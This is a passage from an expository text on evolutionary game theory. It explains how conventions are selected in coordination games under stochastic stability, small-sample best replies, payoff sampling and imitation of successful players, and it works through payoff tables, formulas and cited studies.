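*The Evolution of Social Norms* (Young, 2015) describes an experiment by Edoardo Gallo that tested this prediction. Six buyers bargained repeatedly with a computerised seller over 17 units. Before each demand, a buyer saw some of the demands the seller had made of that buyer's network neighbours in the previous six rounds. In one network, every buyer had four neighbours and saw eight demands. In the other, a star, the buyer at the centre saw ten and the other five saw two each. Towards the end, buyers in the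 first network demanded about 10% more on average than those in the star, as the theory predicts. However, the seller was a program that gave best replies to samples 95% of the time, so the experiment tested only the buyers' side of the model on people.

### When the middle action wins

With two actions, comparing the two resistances is enough. With three or more, a population can move from one convention to another through others, so the comparison requires trees of transitions between conventions. Young illustrated this with a game that has the following payoffs.

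| Player's own choice | Other plays 1 | Other plays 2 | Other plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 5 | 8 |

Each action is the best reply to itself, so there are three conventions, and everyone does best if all play 3. Action 3 also looks safe. Against an opponent equally likely to play 2 or 3, action 3 earns 6.5, compared with 6 for action 2. Against an opponent equally likely to play 1 or 3, action 3 earns 4, compared with 3 for action 1.

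Suppose that each player hears about 40 encounters and breaks ties at random. The cheapest way out of each convention is as follows.

| Starting convention | Mistakes that upset it | What players then switch to |
|---|---|---|
| All play 1 | 5 players choose 2 | 2 |
| All play 2 | 16 players choose 3 | 3 |
| All play 3 | 15 players choose 1 | 2 |

The last row is surprising because players may switch from 3 to 2 even though hardly anyone has been playing 2. If people at convention 3 erred only by playing 2, it would take 24 mistakes to move them to 2. But playing 1 by mistake disrupts the convention much more, because action 3 earns nothing against 1 and action 2 earns 5. When a sample contains 15 players who chose 1 and 25 who chose 3, actions 2 and 3 both earn 5 on average and action 1 earns only 2.25, so players may switch to 2.

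Young proved that the trees need to include only the conventions, not every possible record. (In games where other cycles can last for ever, the trees include those too.) The tree rooted at 2 has an arrow from 1, which requires 5 mistakes, and an arrow from 3, which requires 15, for a total of 20. The tree rooted at 3 with the fewest mistakes has an arrow from 1 to 2, which requires 5, and an arrow from 2 to 3, which requires 16, for a total of 21. Any tree rooted at 1 requires at least 31, because it must include arrows out of both 2 and 3. Convention 2 is therefore the only stochastically stable one, and in the long run people earn 7 instead of 8.

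If action 1 were removed from the game, convention 3 would prevail, because leaving it would take 24 mistakes while leaving convention 2 would take only 16. Whether action 1 is available therefore determines which of the other two conventions prevails, even though almost nobody plays it in the long run. The result also depends on how people learn. If players make no mistakes and reply to samples of just two people's current behaviour, they end up at convention 3 from almost any mixed start.

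Counting mistakes is more reliable here than simulating the process with smaller and smaller values of ε. Wicks and Greenwald give an example with five states in which the true long-run share of one state approaches a third as ε approaches zero. When ε was 0.001, one standard mathematical program calculated a share of 37% and another calculated 31%, because the tiny probabilities magnified rounding errors.

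### More actions and more players

Winning every pairwise comparison is thus not enough to make a convention stochastically stable, but a stricter condition is. *Coordination problems on networks revisited* (2021) cites a theorem by Toshimasa Maruta for symmetric two-player games with any number of actions. If an action is ½-dominant, meaning it is the best reply whenever at least half the population plays it, then its convention is stochastically stable. Action 3 is not ½-dominant, because when half the population plays 3 and the other half plays 1, action 2 earns 5 and action 3 earns only 4. No other action in the game is ½-dominant either, so Maruta's theorem can't be used to find the stochastically stable convention, and it is necessary to work out the trees.

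When people act alone, efficiency is no better at predicting which convention they will select. But groups that can switch together, as in *Stochastic Coalitional Better-response Dynamics and Strong Nash Equilibrium*, would select convention 3.

More players cause further difficulties, even with only two actions. Young (1998) found that in some four-player games where an action gives a payoff only if all four players choose it, both conventions are stochastically stable, although one gives much higher payoffs than the other. *Stochastically Stable Equilibria in Coordination Games with Multiple Populations* (Maruta and Okada, 2009) relates outcomes in games with any number of players to the size and depth of certain basins of attraction. An action with the larger basin is stochastically stable if the basin is also deep enough.

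In some larger games, play never settles. Young constructed a two-player game in which best replies can cycle through twelve steps without ever reaching the game's equilibrium, however little the players sample. Such games seem to be rare, at least when there are many players. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) shows that, among games without payoff ties, all but a small fraction of those with a pure equilibrium (one in which nobody randomises) are weakly acyclic. Adaptive play therefore reaches a convention in nearly all of them if sampling is sufficiently incomplete. *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games* (2026) finds that simple learning rules also reach equilibrium in nearly all such games when players have many actions to choose from. Neither result concerns which equilibrium the players reach or how high their payoffs are there.

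## Small samples of what others are doing

In the models of the last two sections, the safe convention prevails because people occasionally make mistakes, and reaching it can take a very long time. Sandholm showed that small samples can lead a population to the safe convention quickly and without mistakes. In each period of his model of action sampling, one randomly chosen member of a large population reconsiders and plays a best reply to what k others are currently doing.

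### When a single B is enough

If B is 1/k-dominant, it is the best reply to any sample of k people that includes at least one B player, so a person chooses A only if all k people sampled play A. When a share x of the population plays A, this happens with probability x^k.

The number of A players rises by one when a B player reconsiders and sees only As, which has probability (1 − x)x^k. It falls by one when an A player reconsiders and sees at least one B, which has probability x(1 − x^k). The expected change is therefore

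$$(1-x)x^k - x(1-x^k) = x^k - x.$$

This is negative for every mixed population if k is at least two. In a large population, chance variations mostly cancel out, so the share of A players keeps falling until everyone plays B.

In the running game, B is ½-dominant, so the result applies to samples of two. Suppose 90% of the population plays A. An A player then earns 7.2 on average and a B player only 4.2, so anyone who knew the true share would choose A. But only 81% of people who reconsider see two As. The other 19% see at least one B and choose B, so the share of A players falls. The share drops from 95% to 5% in the time each person takes to reconsider about six times.

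The outcome is different when people sample only one other person, because they copy whoever they saw. The expected change in the share of A players is zero, and the share moves up and down at random until it reaches 0% or 100%. The chance that everyone ends up playing A equals the share who started with A.

### Why a third observation helps

In any coordination game with two actions, the safe action is ½-dominant, so samples of two always favour it. With samples of three, the running game has a different outcome. Two As out of three are more than the 60% that A needs, so a person chooses A after seeing two or three As. The expected change in the share of A players is

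$$3x^2(1-x)+x^3-x = x(1-x)(2x-1),$$

which is positive when x is above one half. With samples of four, two As are too few and a person needs three. The expected change is then

$$4x^3(1-x)+x^4-x = x(1-x)(3x^2-x-1),$$

which is positive only when x exceeds (1 + √13)/6, or about 77%. The same calculation for larger samples gives the following results.

| People observed | As needed to choose A | Share of A players above which A takes over |
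|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | none |
| 3 | 2 | 50% |
| 4 | 3 | 77% |
| 5 | 4, or 3 and a coin toss | 73% |
| 6 | 4 | 65% |
| 7 | 5 | 74% |
| 8 | 5 | 60% |
| Everyone | more than 60% | 60% |

So less information can sometimes help the efficient convention. A population that starts with 55% A players ends at all-A if people observe three others, but at all-B if they know the true share. At 55%, B is the better reply because it earns 4.9, while A earns 4.4. But about 57% of people who observe three others see at least two As and choose A. This choice loses them half a point on average, but it moves the population towards a convention in which everyone earns 8.

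The figures vary unevenly because a sample contains a whole number of people. With three observations, the 60% requirement means at least two out of three, which is only a simple majority, while with four it means at least three out of four, or 75%.

If we set this rounding aside, sampling makes the efficient convention slightly harder to reach. At the boundary between the two basins of attraction, the share of people choosing A must equal the share already playing it. If exactly 60% play A, only about half of large samples contain more than 60% As, so too few people choose A to keep the share at 60%. The boundary must therefore be a little higher, at about 61% for samples of 100. Osawa (2026), in *Sampling Logit Equilibrium and Endogenous Payoff Distortion*, derives this shift for large samples in general and finds that it always enlarges the basin of the safe convention.

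The advantage of observing three people also depends on treating the share of As in the sample as the share in the population. Suppose someone initially regards every possible share of A players as equally likely. After seeing two As and one B, they should estimate the share at 3/5, which is the point of indifference. Anyone a little more cautious would need to see three As before choosing A, and B would then win from every mixed start, as it does with samples of two. Sawa and Wu (2023), in *Statistical inference in evolutionary dynamics*, study people who draw inferences from samples in this way and may differ in their preferences. They prove that in games with two actions, behaviour settles into an equilibrium in which people's choices fit their inferences.

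*Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination* (Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber, 2025) cites an analysis by Christoph Brunner and colleagues of experiments on two-player games other than the running game. Samples of 3 to 12 observations fitted people's behaviour best. If people in the running game also use samples of that size, the convention they reach depends on the starting point, and the result for samples of two does not apply.

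### How few people can tip a population

Because Sandholm's theorem is about large populations, it matters how large they have to be. When B is 1/k-dominant, the chance of losing an A player in a given period exceeds the chance of gaining one by a factor of

$$1+\frac{1}{x}+\dots+\frac{1}{x^{k-1}},$$

which is always greater than k. With samples of two, the number of B players is therefore more than twice as likely to rise as to fall. If j people start with B, the chance that B dies out is less than (1/2)^j.

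Sandholm calculated that with samples of two and at least 5% of people starting with B, a population of 381 is enough to keep the chance of failure below one in a million. This is because at least 20 of the 381 must be B players, and (1/2)^20 is just under one in a million. If only 1% start with B, the population must have 1,901 members, which again means at least 20 B players. The number of B players therefore matters more than their share of the population.

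If action B is ⅕-dominant and people observe five others, the population needs only 161 members to achieve the same reliability when 5% start out playing B. Each B player has more influence because more people see them, and seeing one B player is still enough to make someone choose B. But fewer games have a ⅕-dominant action, and the game in our running example does not.

With samples of two, a single B player in a large all-A population has about an even chance of eventually converting everyone. A single A player in an all-B population has almost no chance, because players switch to A only if both of their observations show A. In Kandori, Mailath and Rob's model, by contrast, four of ten players had to play B by mistake to move the population away from all-A.

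Somebody still has to play B first, and action sampling does not explain why anyone would. The first could be a newcomer or someone who plays B by mistake.

### Only some people need small samples

Some people have more information than others. Oyama and colleagues let sample sizes vary and asked how many people must have small samples for the result to hold. One of their examples is a game with these payoffs, where ε is a small positive number.

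| Player's own choice | Other plays 1 | Other plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 + ε |

Everyone earns 4 if all play action 1, and barely more than 3 if all play action 2. But if a quarter of the population plays 2, action 1 earns only 3 on average and action 2 earns slightly more. Action 2 is therefore ¼-dominant, and if a few people play it at the start, a population whose members each observe four others will switch to it despite the lower payoff.

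The same thing happens if just over 37% of people observe exactly four others, however much the rest know. Oyama and colleagues derive this figure from a condition they call k-goodness. If λ_ℓ is the share of people who observe ℓ others, the condition is

$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\lambda_\ell\left[1-\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)^{\ell}\right]>\frac{1}{k}.$$

Suppose 1/k of the population plays the 1/k-dominant action. The left side of the condition is then the probability that someone who reconsiders has a sample of at most k and sees at least one person playing that action. If this probability exceeds 1/k, people with small samples are enough to make the action spread, even if everyone with a larger sample rejects it. The condition also ensures that the action spreads from any smaller share.

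Once more than 1/k of the population plays the action, people with larger samples no longer hold it back. The proof uses a fair die with k faces. In any number of throws, at least one face must come up at least 1/k of the time. Since all faces are equally likely to do this, each has a probability of at least 1/k of doing so. Similarly, when 1/k of the population plays the action, at least 1/k of the people with any given sample size will see it in at least 1/k of their sample, which is often enough for them to choose it.

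If samples of one, two, three and four are equally common, the people who draw them must make up just over 51% of the population. Oyama and colleagues also consider a population where each person has a small, independent chance of observing each of the others, so the number observed follows a Poisson distribution. If people who observe nobody do not reconsider, action 2 takes over when the distribution's parameter is below about 4.97, which corresponds to an average of about five observations.

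When everyone else has more information, k-goodness for samples of two requires two thirds of people to have samples of that size. That share is enough in any game with two actions, but the game in the running example needs slightly less.

### Mixed sample sizes and lasting mismatches

If everyone has the same sample size, and it is greater than one, a mixed population does not last. Arigapudi and colleagues prove that at most one mixture would then keep the share of A players constant, and that any small disturbance moves the population away from it. When some people have small samples and others have large ones, a mixture can be stable.

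Suppose a share θ of people in the running game observe two others, and the rest know exactly how many people play A. Below 60% A, the informed people choose B and the population ends at all-B. Above 60%, the informed people choose A, and the others choose it with probability x². The share of A players is then constant when

$$\theta x^2+(1-\theta)=x.$$

One solution is x = 1, the efficient convention. The other, x = (1 − θ)/θ, lies between 60% and 100% if θ is between 50% and 62.5%, and the population then returns to it after small disturbances. The table shows where a population ends up if it starts with more than 60% but less than 100% A players.

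| People who observe only two others | Final share of A players | Meetings that end in a mismatch | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100% | 0% | 8 |
| 55% | 82% | 30% | 6.1 |
| 60% | 67% | 44% | 5.1 |
| 65% | 0% | 0% | 6 |

When 60% of people observe only two others, the population would be better off at the inefficient convention, because so many meetings end in a mismatch. The informed people always choose A, which is the best reply, but this doesn't get the others to choose it too. The efficient convention is unstable in this case, because if a few people start to play B, those with small samples adopt it faster than others give it up.

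This range of θ is narrow, and all-B remains stable throughout it. Mismatches may be a more serious problem when two groups want different conventions. In one of Arigapudi and colleagues' examples, each group gains 20 times as much from matching on its favourite action as from matching on the other. Half the people in each group observe three members of the other group, and half observe 1,000. In one stable state, about 65% of meetings end in a mismatch.

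Arigapudi and colleagues give two reasons why people may keep relying on small samples, even if they do badly as a result. First, new buyers and sellers keep entering the housing market, where they deal with experienced investors. Second, research by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people trust small samples too much, so they may see no reason to gather more information.

### When small samples help efficiency

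Sandholm's theorem applies to any 1/k-dominant action, including an efficient one. Let a be the payoff to matching on A in the running game, with the other payoffs unchanged. A is then the better reply when more than 6/(a + 2) of the population plays it, so it is 1/k-dominant if a is greater than 6k − 2. This means a must exceed 10 for samples of two, 16 for samples of three, and 22 for samples of four. A also becomes safe when a exceeds 10.

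If matching on A gave a payoff of 12, for example, people who observed two others would reach all-A from nearly any start. People who observed three would do so only if more than 50% started with A. In the original game, by contrast, samples of three favor A more than samples of two do.

Sandholm shows that when a mismatch has a payoff of zero, an action is 1/k-dominant if the payoff from matching on it is more than k − 1 times the payoff from matching on any other action. With samples of two, any advantage is enough, so the better computer in Kandori, Mailath and Rob's dormitory would spread from almost any starting point. With samples of five, it would need to be more than four times as good.

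In games with three actions, small samples can favour the efficient convention even if no action is ½-dominant. One example is Young's game from the previous section, whose conventions have payoffs of 6, 7 and 8. Rare mistakes favour the convention with a payoff of 7, but Oyama and colleagues prove that samples of two favour the one with a payoff of 8. The table shows how a person replies to each possible sample.

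| The two people observed play | Best reply |
|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 |
| 2 and 2 | 2 |
| 2 and 3 | 3 |
| 3 and 3 | 3 |

A person chooses action 1 only after seeing it twice, so action 1 dies out. Once action 1 is gone, a person chooses action 2 only after seeing it twice, so action 2 dies out too. Action 3 may become less common at first. If 60% of people start with action 1, 10% with action 2 and 30% with action 3, only 15% of the first people to reconsider choose action 3. Its share recovers as action 1 disappears.

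A "bilingual" option can also help a population reach the efficient convention. Suppose that people in the running game can pay a fee to choose C, which lets them use whichever of A and B the other person uses, and that two C players use A. Only C players pay the fee. The game then has exactly the form of Oyama and colleagues' example of a bilingual game with samples of two.

Someone who sees one A and one B now chooses C if the fee is below 2, because on average C earns 7 minus the fee, B earns 5 and A earns 4. Someone who sees one B and one C chooses C if the fee is below 1, because C earns 7 minus the fee and B earns 6. When the fee is below 1, then, a person chooses B only after seeing two Bs, and B dies out. People then drop C too, because A gives them the same matches without the fee.

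If the fee is below 1, the population therefore reaches the efficient convention from nearly every starting point, although hardly anyone ends up using C. If the fee is between 1 and 2, either convention can last. If it is above 2, the population settles on the safe convention, as before.

### Small samples and noisy choices

People may not always choose the action that looks best, even with good information. Osawa combines small samples with logit choice, under which people are less likely to make a mistake the more it would lower their payoff. Each person observes k others, works out what each action would earn against them, and then chooses with some randomness. A sampling logit equilibrium is a state in which the share of people choosing each action equals the share already playing it.

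In a coordination game with two actions, let q be the share of the population that must play the safe action for the two actions to be equally good replies. Osawa proves that the game has a single equilibrium at every level of noise if and only if q is at most 1/k, where k is the sample size. That equilibrium approaches the safe convention as the noise vanishes. In the running game, q is 40%, so the condition holds only for samples of one or two. With larger samples and little noise, there are three equilibria: one near all-A, one near all-B, and an unstable mixture between them. The outcome then depends on the starting point again.

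With samples of one, the population drifts in no particular direction if people make no mistakes. Under logit choice it moves towards B, because people lose less by mistakenly choosing B than by mistakenly choosing A, and so do it more often. If the noise is 1, about 12% of the population plays A in equilibrium with samples of one, and about 0.5% with samples of two.

Noise also produces the first B players, which action sampling alone does not. With the same noise, a large population that starts with everyone playing A reaches an even split after each person has reconsidered about seven times with samples of two, or about 41 times with samples of one.

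In *Fast Convergence in Evolutionary Equilibrium Selection*, Kreindler and Young (2011) call such a change fast if the expected time until most people have switched stays below some fixed limit, however large the population. They call the safe action the innovation and the other action the status quo. In their simplified game, players who mismatch get a payoff of zero and the innovation is better for everyone, so fast change is desirable.

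Their results also cover games in which the safe action is worse, because logit choices depend only on the difference between what the two actions earn. The running game therefore produces the same choices as one where matching on B pays 6, matching on A pays 4 and a mismatch pays nothing. Matching on B pays 50% more than matching on A in that version, but in the original game the same choices, made at the same speed, take everyone from a payoff of 8 to one close to 6.

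## Small samples of one's own payoffs

A person who replies to a sample of other people's choices has to know what each action would earn against those choices. Osborne and Rubinstein (1998), in *Games with Procedurally Rational Players*, consider people who lack that knowledge. In one of their examples, a newcomer to a town tries each road to work once or several times, and from then on takes the one that was best on average. The newcomer may reject the best road because a baseball game happened to congest it on the day of the trial. Once newcomers settle on a road, they become part of the traffic that later newcomers meet.

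Osborne and Rubinstein call such people procedurally rational. *Stability of Equilibria in Games with Procedurally Rational Players* (Sethi, 2000) models how a large population of them changes over time. People leave at a steady rate and are replaced by newcomers, who try every action and keep the one that paid most. If a share x of the population plays A and a newcomer settles on A with probability w, then x changes at a rate of w − x.

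Newcomers meet different people in each trial, so they may compare a lucky trial of A with an unlucky trial of B. They don't notice this, because they need not know how their payoffs depend on other people. Sandholm, Izquierdo and Izquierdo (2019) point out in *Stability for Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics* that newcomers need not even know they are playing a game.

### One trial of each action

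In the running game, a newcomer chooses A exactly when the trial of A met an A player, because A then gives 8, which is more than either possible payoff to B. Otherwise A gives 0, which is no better than B. A trial of A meets an A player with probability x, so w − x is zero and the share of A players has no tendency to rise or fall. It wanders at random, as it does when people observe only one other person.

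With one trial, only the order of the payoffs matters. Raising the payoff to matching on A from 8 to 80 would change nothing. Sethi showed that the outcome depends on who does worse in a mismatch. Suppose we swap the mismatch payoffs, so that the A player gets 4 and the B player 0. A now wins if its trial meets an A player, and also if its trial meets a B player while the trial of B meets an A player. This gives

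$$w-x = x+(1-x)x-x = x(1-x),$$

which is positive in every mixed population, so the efficient convention takes over. Sethi notes that this kind of selection can be fast and requires no mistakes, unlike selection by stochastic stability. But stochastic stability can separate conventions that one-trial learning treats alike, as it does in the original running game.

*Fast and Scalable Global Convergence in Single-Optimum Decentralized Coordination Problems* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Rodríguez, 2022) proves that adding some noise to payoff sampling can quickly produce efficient results in such problems. But noise does not help one-trial learners in the running game. If a small share of newcomers choose at random, a large population drifts towards an even split, where half of all meetings are mismatches and the average payoff is 4.5.

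### Two trials of each action

A newcomer who tries each action twice compares two totals.

| A players met in two trials | Probability | Total if the trials were of A | Total if the trials were of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | x² | 16 | 8 |
| 1 | 2x(1 − x) | 8 | 10 |
| 0 | (1 − x)² | 0 | 12 |

The trials of A and the trials of B meet different people, so any total for A may come up against any total for B. A total of 16 for A always wins, and a total of 0 always loses. A total of 8 ties if both trials of B met A players, which has probability x², and otherwise loses. If half of the newcomers with a tie choose A, then

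$$w = x^2+\tfrac12\cdot 2x(1-x)\cdot x^2 = x^2+x^3(1-x),$$

and the share of A players changes at a rate of

$$w-x = -x(1-x)(1-x^2).$$

This is negative whenever x is between 0 and 1, so the population moves to B from every mixed start.

A trial of A against a B player earns 4 to 6 less than a trial of B, while a trial of A against an A player earns only 2 to 4 more. A newcomer who tries A once against each type of player will therefore see A do no better than B.

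The move away from all-A starts slowly, though, because newcomers with one bad trial of A usually get a tie, and half of those who tie choose A. The share of A players falls from 95% to 5% after the population has been replaced about 14 times, compared with about six times when people observe two others and reply to what they see. Starting from 99%, the fall takes about 56 replacements, compared with about eight.

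The result depends on how ties are broken. Sandholm and colleagues find it most natural to assume that people who reconsider and get a tie keep their current action. The rate of change is then −x(1 − x)(1 − 2x³), which is positive when x is above about 79%, so all-A can survive small disturbances. If the payoff from matching on A were slightly above 8, A would do better in the comparisons that now tie, and it would spread from any share above 71%. If the payoff were slightly below 8, B would do better in those comparisons and would again take over from every mixed start.

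With three or more trials, both conventions can last even if ties split evenly.

| Trials of each action | Share of A players above which A takes over |
|---|---|
| 1 | no drift |
| 2 | none |
| 3 | 66% |
| 4 | 72% |
| 5 | 67% |
| Very many | 60% |

So in the running game, two trials are worse for the efficient convention than one or three. Mailath's game of workers has the same 60% threshold for a best reply, but low effort always gives a payoff of 3, so trying high effort k times leads to the same choices as observing k co-workers. With three trials, the boundary is therefore 50%.

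### When a few deviants can upset a convention

Srinivas Arigapudi, Yuval Heller and Igal Milchtaich give a general test in *Instability of Defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma Under Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics*. Suppose nearly everyone plays an action s, and a small share ε plays the only other action, t. Someone who tries each action k times will rarely meet more than one t player, and the chance of meeting one while trying a given action is about kε. If that one meeting makes the person choose t, then t gains players at a rate of at least kε and loses them at a rate of ε, so it spreads when k is two or more.

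There are two ways this can happen. Write U(t, s) for what a t player earns against an s player, and similarly for the other pairs. Meeting a t player while trying t can make t look better than s:

$$U(t,t)+(k-1)\,U(t,s) > k\,U(s,s).$$

Meeting a t player while trying s can make s look worse than t, which the theorem's authors call spoiling:

$$k\,U(t,s) > U(s,t)+(k-1)\,U(s,s).$$

For k of two or more, the convention s is unstable if either inequality holds and stable if both are reversed. When the two sides of either inequality are equal, the outcome may depend on how people break ties.

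For all-B in the running game, the inequalities become 8 > 6k and 0 > 6k − 2. Both are false when k is 2 or more, so all-B is stable. For all-A, they become 4k + 2 > 8k, which is false, and 4k > 8k − 8, which is true only when k is below 2. All-A is therefore stable with three or more trials. With two trials, the two sides of the second inequality are equal, which is the tie calculated above.

With two trials of each action, the test can also make both conventions unstable. Suppose again that everyone who meets an A player receives a bonus of 10, which leaves best replies unchanged. Where almost everyone plays B, someone trying A twice may meet one A player, earn 18 in total, and prefer A to B, which earned 12. They attribute the bonus to playing A, although it came from meeting an A player. Where almost everyone plays A, someone who meets one B player while trying A also earns 18 in total,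 and prefers B, which earned 28. The population settles at about 29% A. About 41% of meetings are then mismatches, and the average payoff is 7.4 per meeting, compared with 18 if everyone played A.

With more than two actions, a group of rare actions may help one another spread, so the full condition covers every such group. Izquierdo and Izquierdo (2022) show in *Stability of strict equilibria in best experienced payoff dynamics* that eliminating harmless actions one at a time is enough. With 11 actions, this reduces the number of groups to check from about a thousand to at most ten.

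Young's three-action game has conventions that pay 6, 7 and 8. The convention that pays 6 is unstable with two to five trials, because a player who tries action 1 earns nothing against someone playing 2 or 3, and one such meeting is enough to make action 2 look better. The other two conventions are both stable with two or more trials, so payoff sampling rules out the worst convention but can still leave the population at the one that pays 7.

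When people meet in pairs and mismatches pay nothing, a convention is unstable if another pays more than k times as much, again for k of two or more. In larger groups where only unanimity pays, every convention is stable, however bad it is, because a single deviant is not enough for someone trying another action to see it succeed.

### The stag-hunt study

In *Coordinating cooperation in stag-hunt game*, Bairagya and Chakraborty (2025) use payoff sampling to study how early humans came to hunt together. Two hunters earn 1 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets S and the defector gets T. In a standard stag hunt, T is at least 0 and S is negative. Bairagya and Chakraborty argue that people who care about their reputation would rather be cheated than cheat, so they assume that S and T are both negative, with T lower than S.

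Each hunter starts with a belief about how likely the other is to cooperate. They imagine trying each action against an opponent who behaves as they believe, predict each other's choices in the same way, and adjust their beliefs step by step until the beliefs stop changing.

With one imagined trial of each action, the hunters end up cooperating unless both start out certain that the other will defect. With two trials, mutual defection can also be stable, but only if a lone cooperator loses more than 1 and a lone defector loses less than twice what a lone cooperator loses. This is the case when S is −1.5 and T is −2, for example. The outcome then depends on the hunters' initial beliefs, as it does for hunters who maximise their expected payoff.

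Bairagya and Chakraborty then let these types of hunter compete, averaging payoffs over all initial beliefs. In their numerical results, a population of one-trial hunters resists invasion both by two-trial hunters and by hunters who maximise expected payoff. For most values of S and T, one-trial hunters can also invade a population of maximisers. The maximisers do worse because they may settle on mutual defection when they start out pessimistic.

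However, the assumption about reputation makes cooperation the safe action as well as the efficient one. If we rescale the running game in the same way, S is −3 and T is −1, which reverses their order. As Sethi's analysis implies, one-trial learners then tend towards neither convention. The study therefore shows that less careful learners can do better when efficiency and safety agree, but not that they would overcome a conflict between the two.

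### Own trials and other people's experience

People who sample payoffs try every action, including any that nobody else uses, while people who copy successful others can't take up an unused action. The two rules can also move a population in opposite directions. When 90% play A in the running game, A players earn more on average, so people who copy the group with the higher average will choose A. But nearly 12% of people who try each action twice will choose B, which is more than the 10% already playing it.

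People may also learn about payoffs from friends or online reviews, where they hear more about popular choices. Danenberg and Spiegler (2023), in *Representative Sampling Equilibrium*, consider a choice between two hotels whose average quality differs by one standard deviation of the quality of a stay. If people hear 30 reports, half about each hotel, about 99.7% choose the better one. If the reports are in proportion to the hotels' popularity, only about 92.5% do. The worse hotel has fewer guests, so people hear fewer reports about it, and the average of those reports is more often misleadingly high.

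### Evidence that people learn this way

Some of the evidence comes from the prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting always pays more than cooperating against the same opponent. If mutual cooperation pays 1 and mutual defection pays 0, payoff sampling with two trials predicts that 24% to 33% of people will cooperate when a lone cooperator loses less than 1, and that nobody will when the loss is greater. With three trials, the cut-off falls to one half. Cooperation survives because some people happen to meet cooperators when they try cooperating and defectors when they try defecting.

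Arigapudi, Heller and Milchtaich compare these predictions with Friederike Mengel's review of 29 laboratory sessions, in which subjects cooperated 37% of the time on average, somewhat above the predicted range. The predictions fit the pattern across games better. Subjects cooperated less when a lone cooperator lost more, but the gain from defecting against a cooperator made no difference. Theories in which people make random errors or care about others' payoffs can also produce a 37% rate, but most of them predict that this gain matters. Arigapudi, Heller and Milchtaich suggest that payoff sampling might fit even better in experiments where subjects see only their own payoffs, which is closer to the newcomer's situation when choosing a road.

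Danenberg and Spiegler cite experiments and research on online reviews which found that people take averages at face value and pay too little attention to the number of observations behind them. Bairagya and Chakraborty cite experiments with two-action games in which payoff sampling predicted behaviour better than Nash equilibrium did. These findings make the rule plausible, but they do not test its prediction that two trials of each action would lead people in the running game to the worse convention.

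## Copying the successful

In the running game, two A players who meet each earn the highest possible payoff. People who copy whichever action earned the most may therefore adopt A even when it is rare and a poor reply to what most people do. Robson and Vega-Redondo (1996) built a model on this idea in *Efficient Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching*. Their model gives the strongest argument that learning leads to the efficient convention.

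### Two players who happen to meet

Imitation alone does not produce Robson and Vega-Redondo's result. The players in Kandori, Mailath and Rob's model can also be seen as imitators, but they compare what each action would earn on average against the whole population. In Robson and Vega-Redondo's model, people play in random pairs, then switch to the action whose users actually earned more on average. In both models, everyone occasionally makes a mistake.

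Suppose ten people meet in pairs once per period and all play B, until two play A by mistake in the same period. The two meet each other with probability 1/9. If they do, they earn 8 each while the other eight people earn 6 each, so everyone who reconsiders switches to A. Otherwise, the two earn nothing and go back to B. A single mistake never starts a switch to A, because a lone A player always meets a B player and earns nothing.

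The table shows how often A players earn more than B players, on average, for each possible number of A players.

| A players among ten | Chance that A earns more |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 11% |
| 3 | 0% |
| 4 | 5% |
| 5 | 24% |
| 6 | 62% |
| 7 or more | 100% |

Three A players do have less chance than two, as the third row shows, because at least one of the three must meet a B player. The A players therefore average at most 5.33, while the B players average 5.71.

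The table also shows that leaving all-A takes four mistakes. After three, the seven remaining A players always earn more than the B players. After four, the B players earn more if each of them meets an A player, which happens with probability 38%. They then earn 4 each, while the six A players average 2.67 because four of them earn nothing. Leaving all-B takes only two mistakes, so when mistakes are rare enough the population spends nearly all its time at all-A, the efficient convention. In the 1993 model, leaving all-A also takes four mistakes, but leaving all-B takes seven.

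Suppose that j people in a population of N play B by mistake and all of them meet A players. The B players earn 4 each, and the A players average 8(N − 2j)/(N − j). The A players' average is below 4 when j is more than N/3. In a population of 100, it therefore takes 34 mistakes to leave all-A, but still only two to leave all-B.

These counts agree with the general proof that Miękisz outlines in *Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching of Players*. In a large enough population, some number k of mistakes can start a move to the efficient convention, while leaving it takes more than k. In the running game, k is 2.

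How large the population must be for the efficient convention to prevail depends on the payoffs. Suppose a B player who meets an A player earns 7.9 instead of 4. A lone B player among 79 A players then earns 7.9, while the A players average just under 7.9 because one of them earned nothing. One mistake is now enough to leave all-A, while leaving all-B still takes two. By Miękisz's formula, the safe convention prevails in this game if the population is no larger than 80.

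### How much luck the result needs

In the 1993 model, which excludes luck in the pairing, two A players among ten earn 8/9 on average, so nobody would copy them. Robson and Vega-Redondo include this luck, which makes a large difference even when mistakes are fairly common. The table shows the share of time that ten people spend at all-A in the running game if everyone reconsiders in every period.

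| Chance that a player errs | One round of random pairing | Payoffs averaged over all opponents |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 45% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 80% | 0.07% |
| 5% | 95% | 0.008% |
| 1% | 99.8% | 0.00006% |

Robson and Vega-Redondo also found that the population reaches the efficient convention relatively fast. If people err 1% of the time, ten players starting at all-B take about 2,200 periods on average to leave it, compared with about 860 billion in the 1993 model.

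But people often meet several partners before they reconsider, so luck begins to average out. *Random matching in adaptive dynamics* (Ellison, Fudenberg and Imhof, 2009) examines how much this matters. Two mistakes can still be enough to move the population away from all-B, however many rounds of pairing a period has, because the two A players might meet in every round. With m rounds, this happens with probability 1/(N − 1)^m, which is small but positive. The efficient convention therefore prevails if mistakes become vanishingly rare while the number of rounds stays fixed. If instead the number of rounds grows while the mistake rate stays fixed, the population's behaviour approaches that of the 1993 model, in which the safe convention prevails.

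Ellison and colleagues conclude that which result applies depends on how rare mistakes are compared with the number of rounds. In the running game with ten players and ten rounds per period, the two A players come out ahead only if they meet in at least eight rounds, and the probability of that is about one in 1.2 million. With ten rounds, the efficient convention therefore has the advantage only if people err less than about once in 2,000 choices. With a single round, it has the advantage at any error rate below about 18%.

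A large population reduces the effect of luck, much as many rounds do. Suppose 40% of people play A, too few for A to be the better reply. Among ten people, lucky pairings put the A players ahead in one period out of 21. Among 100 people, they do so in about one period out of 31,000.

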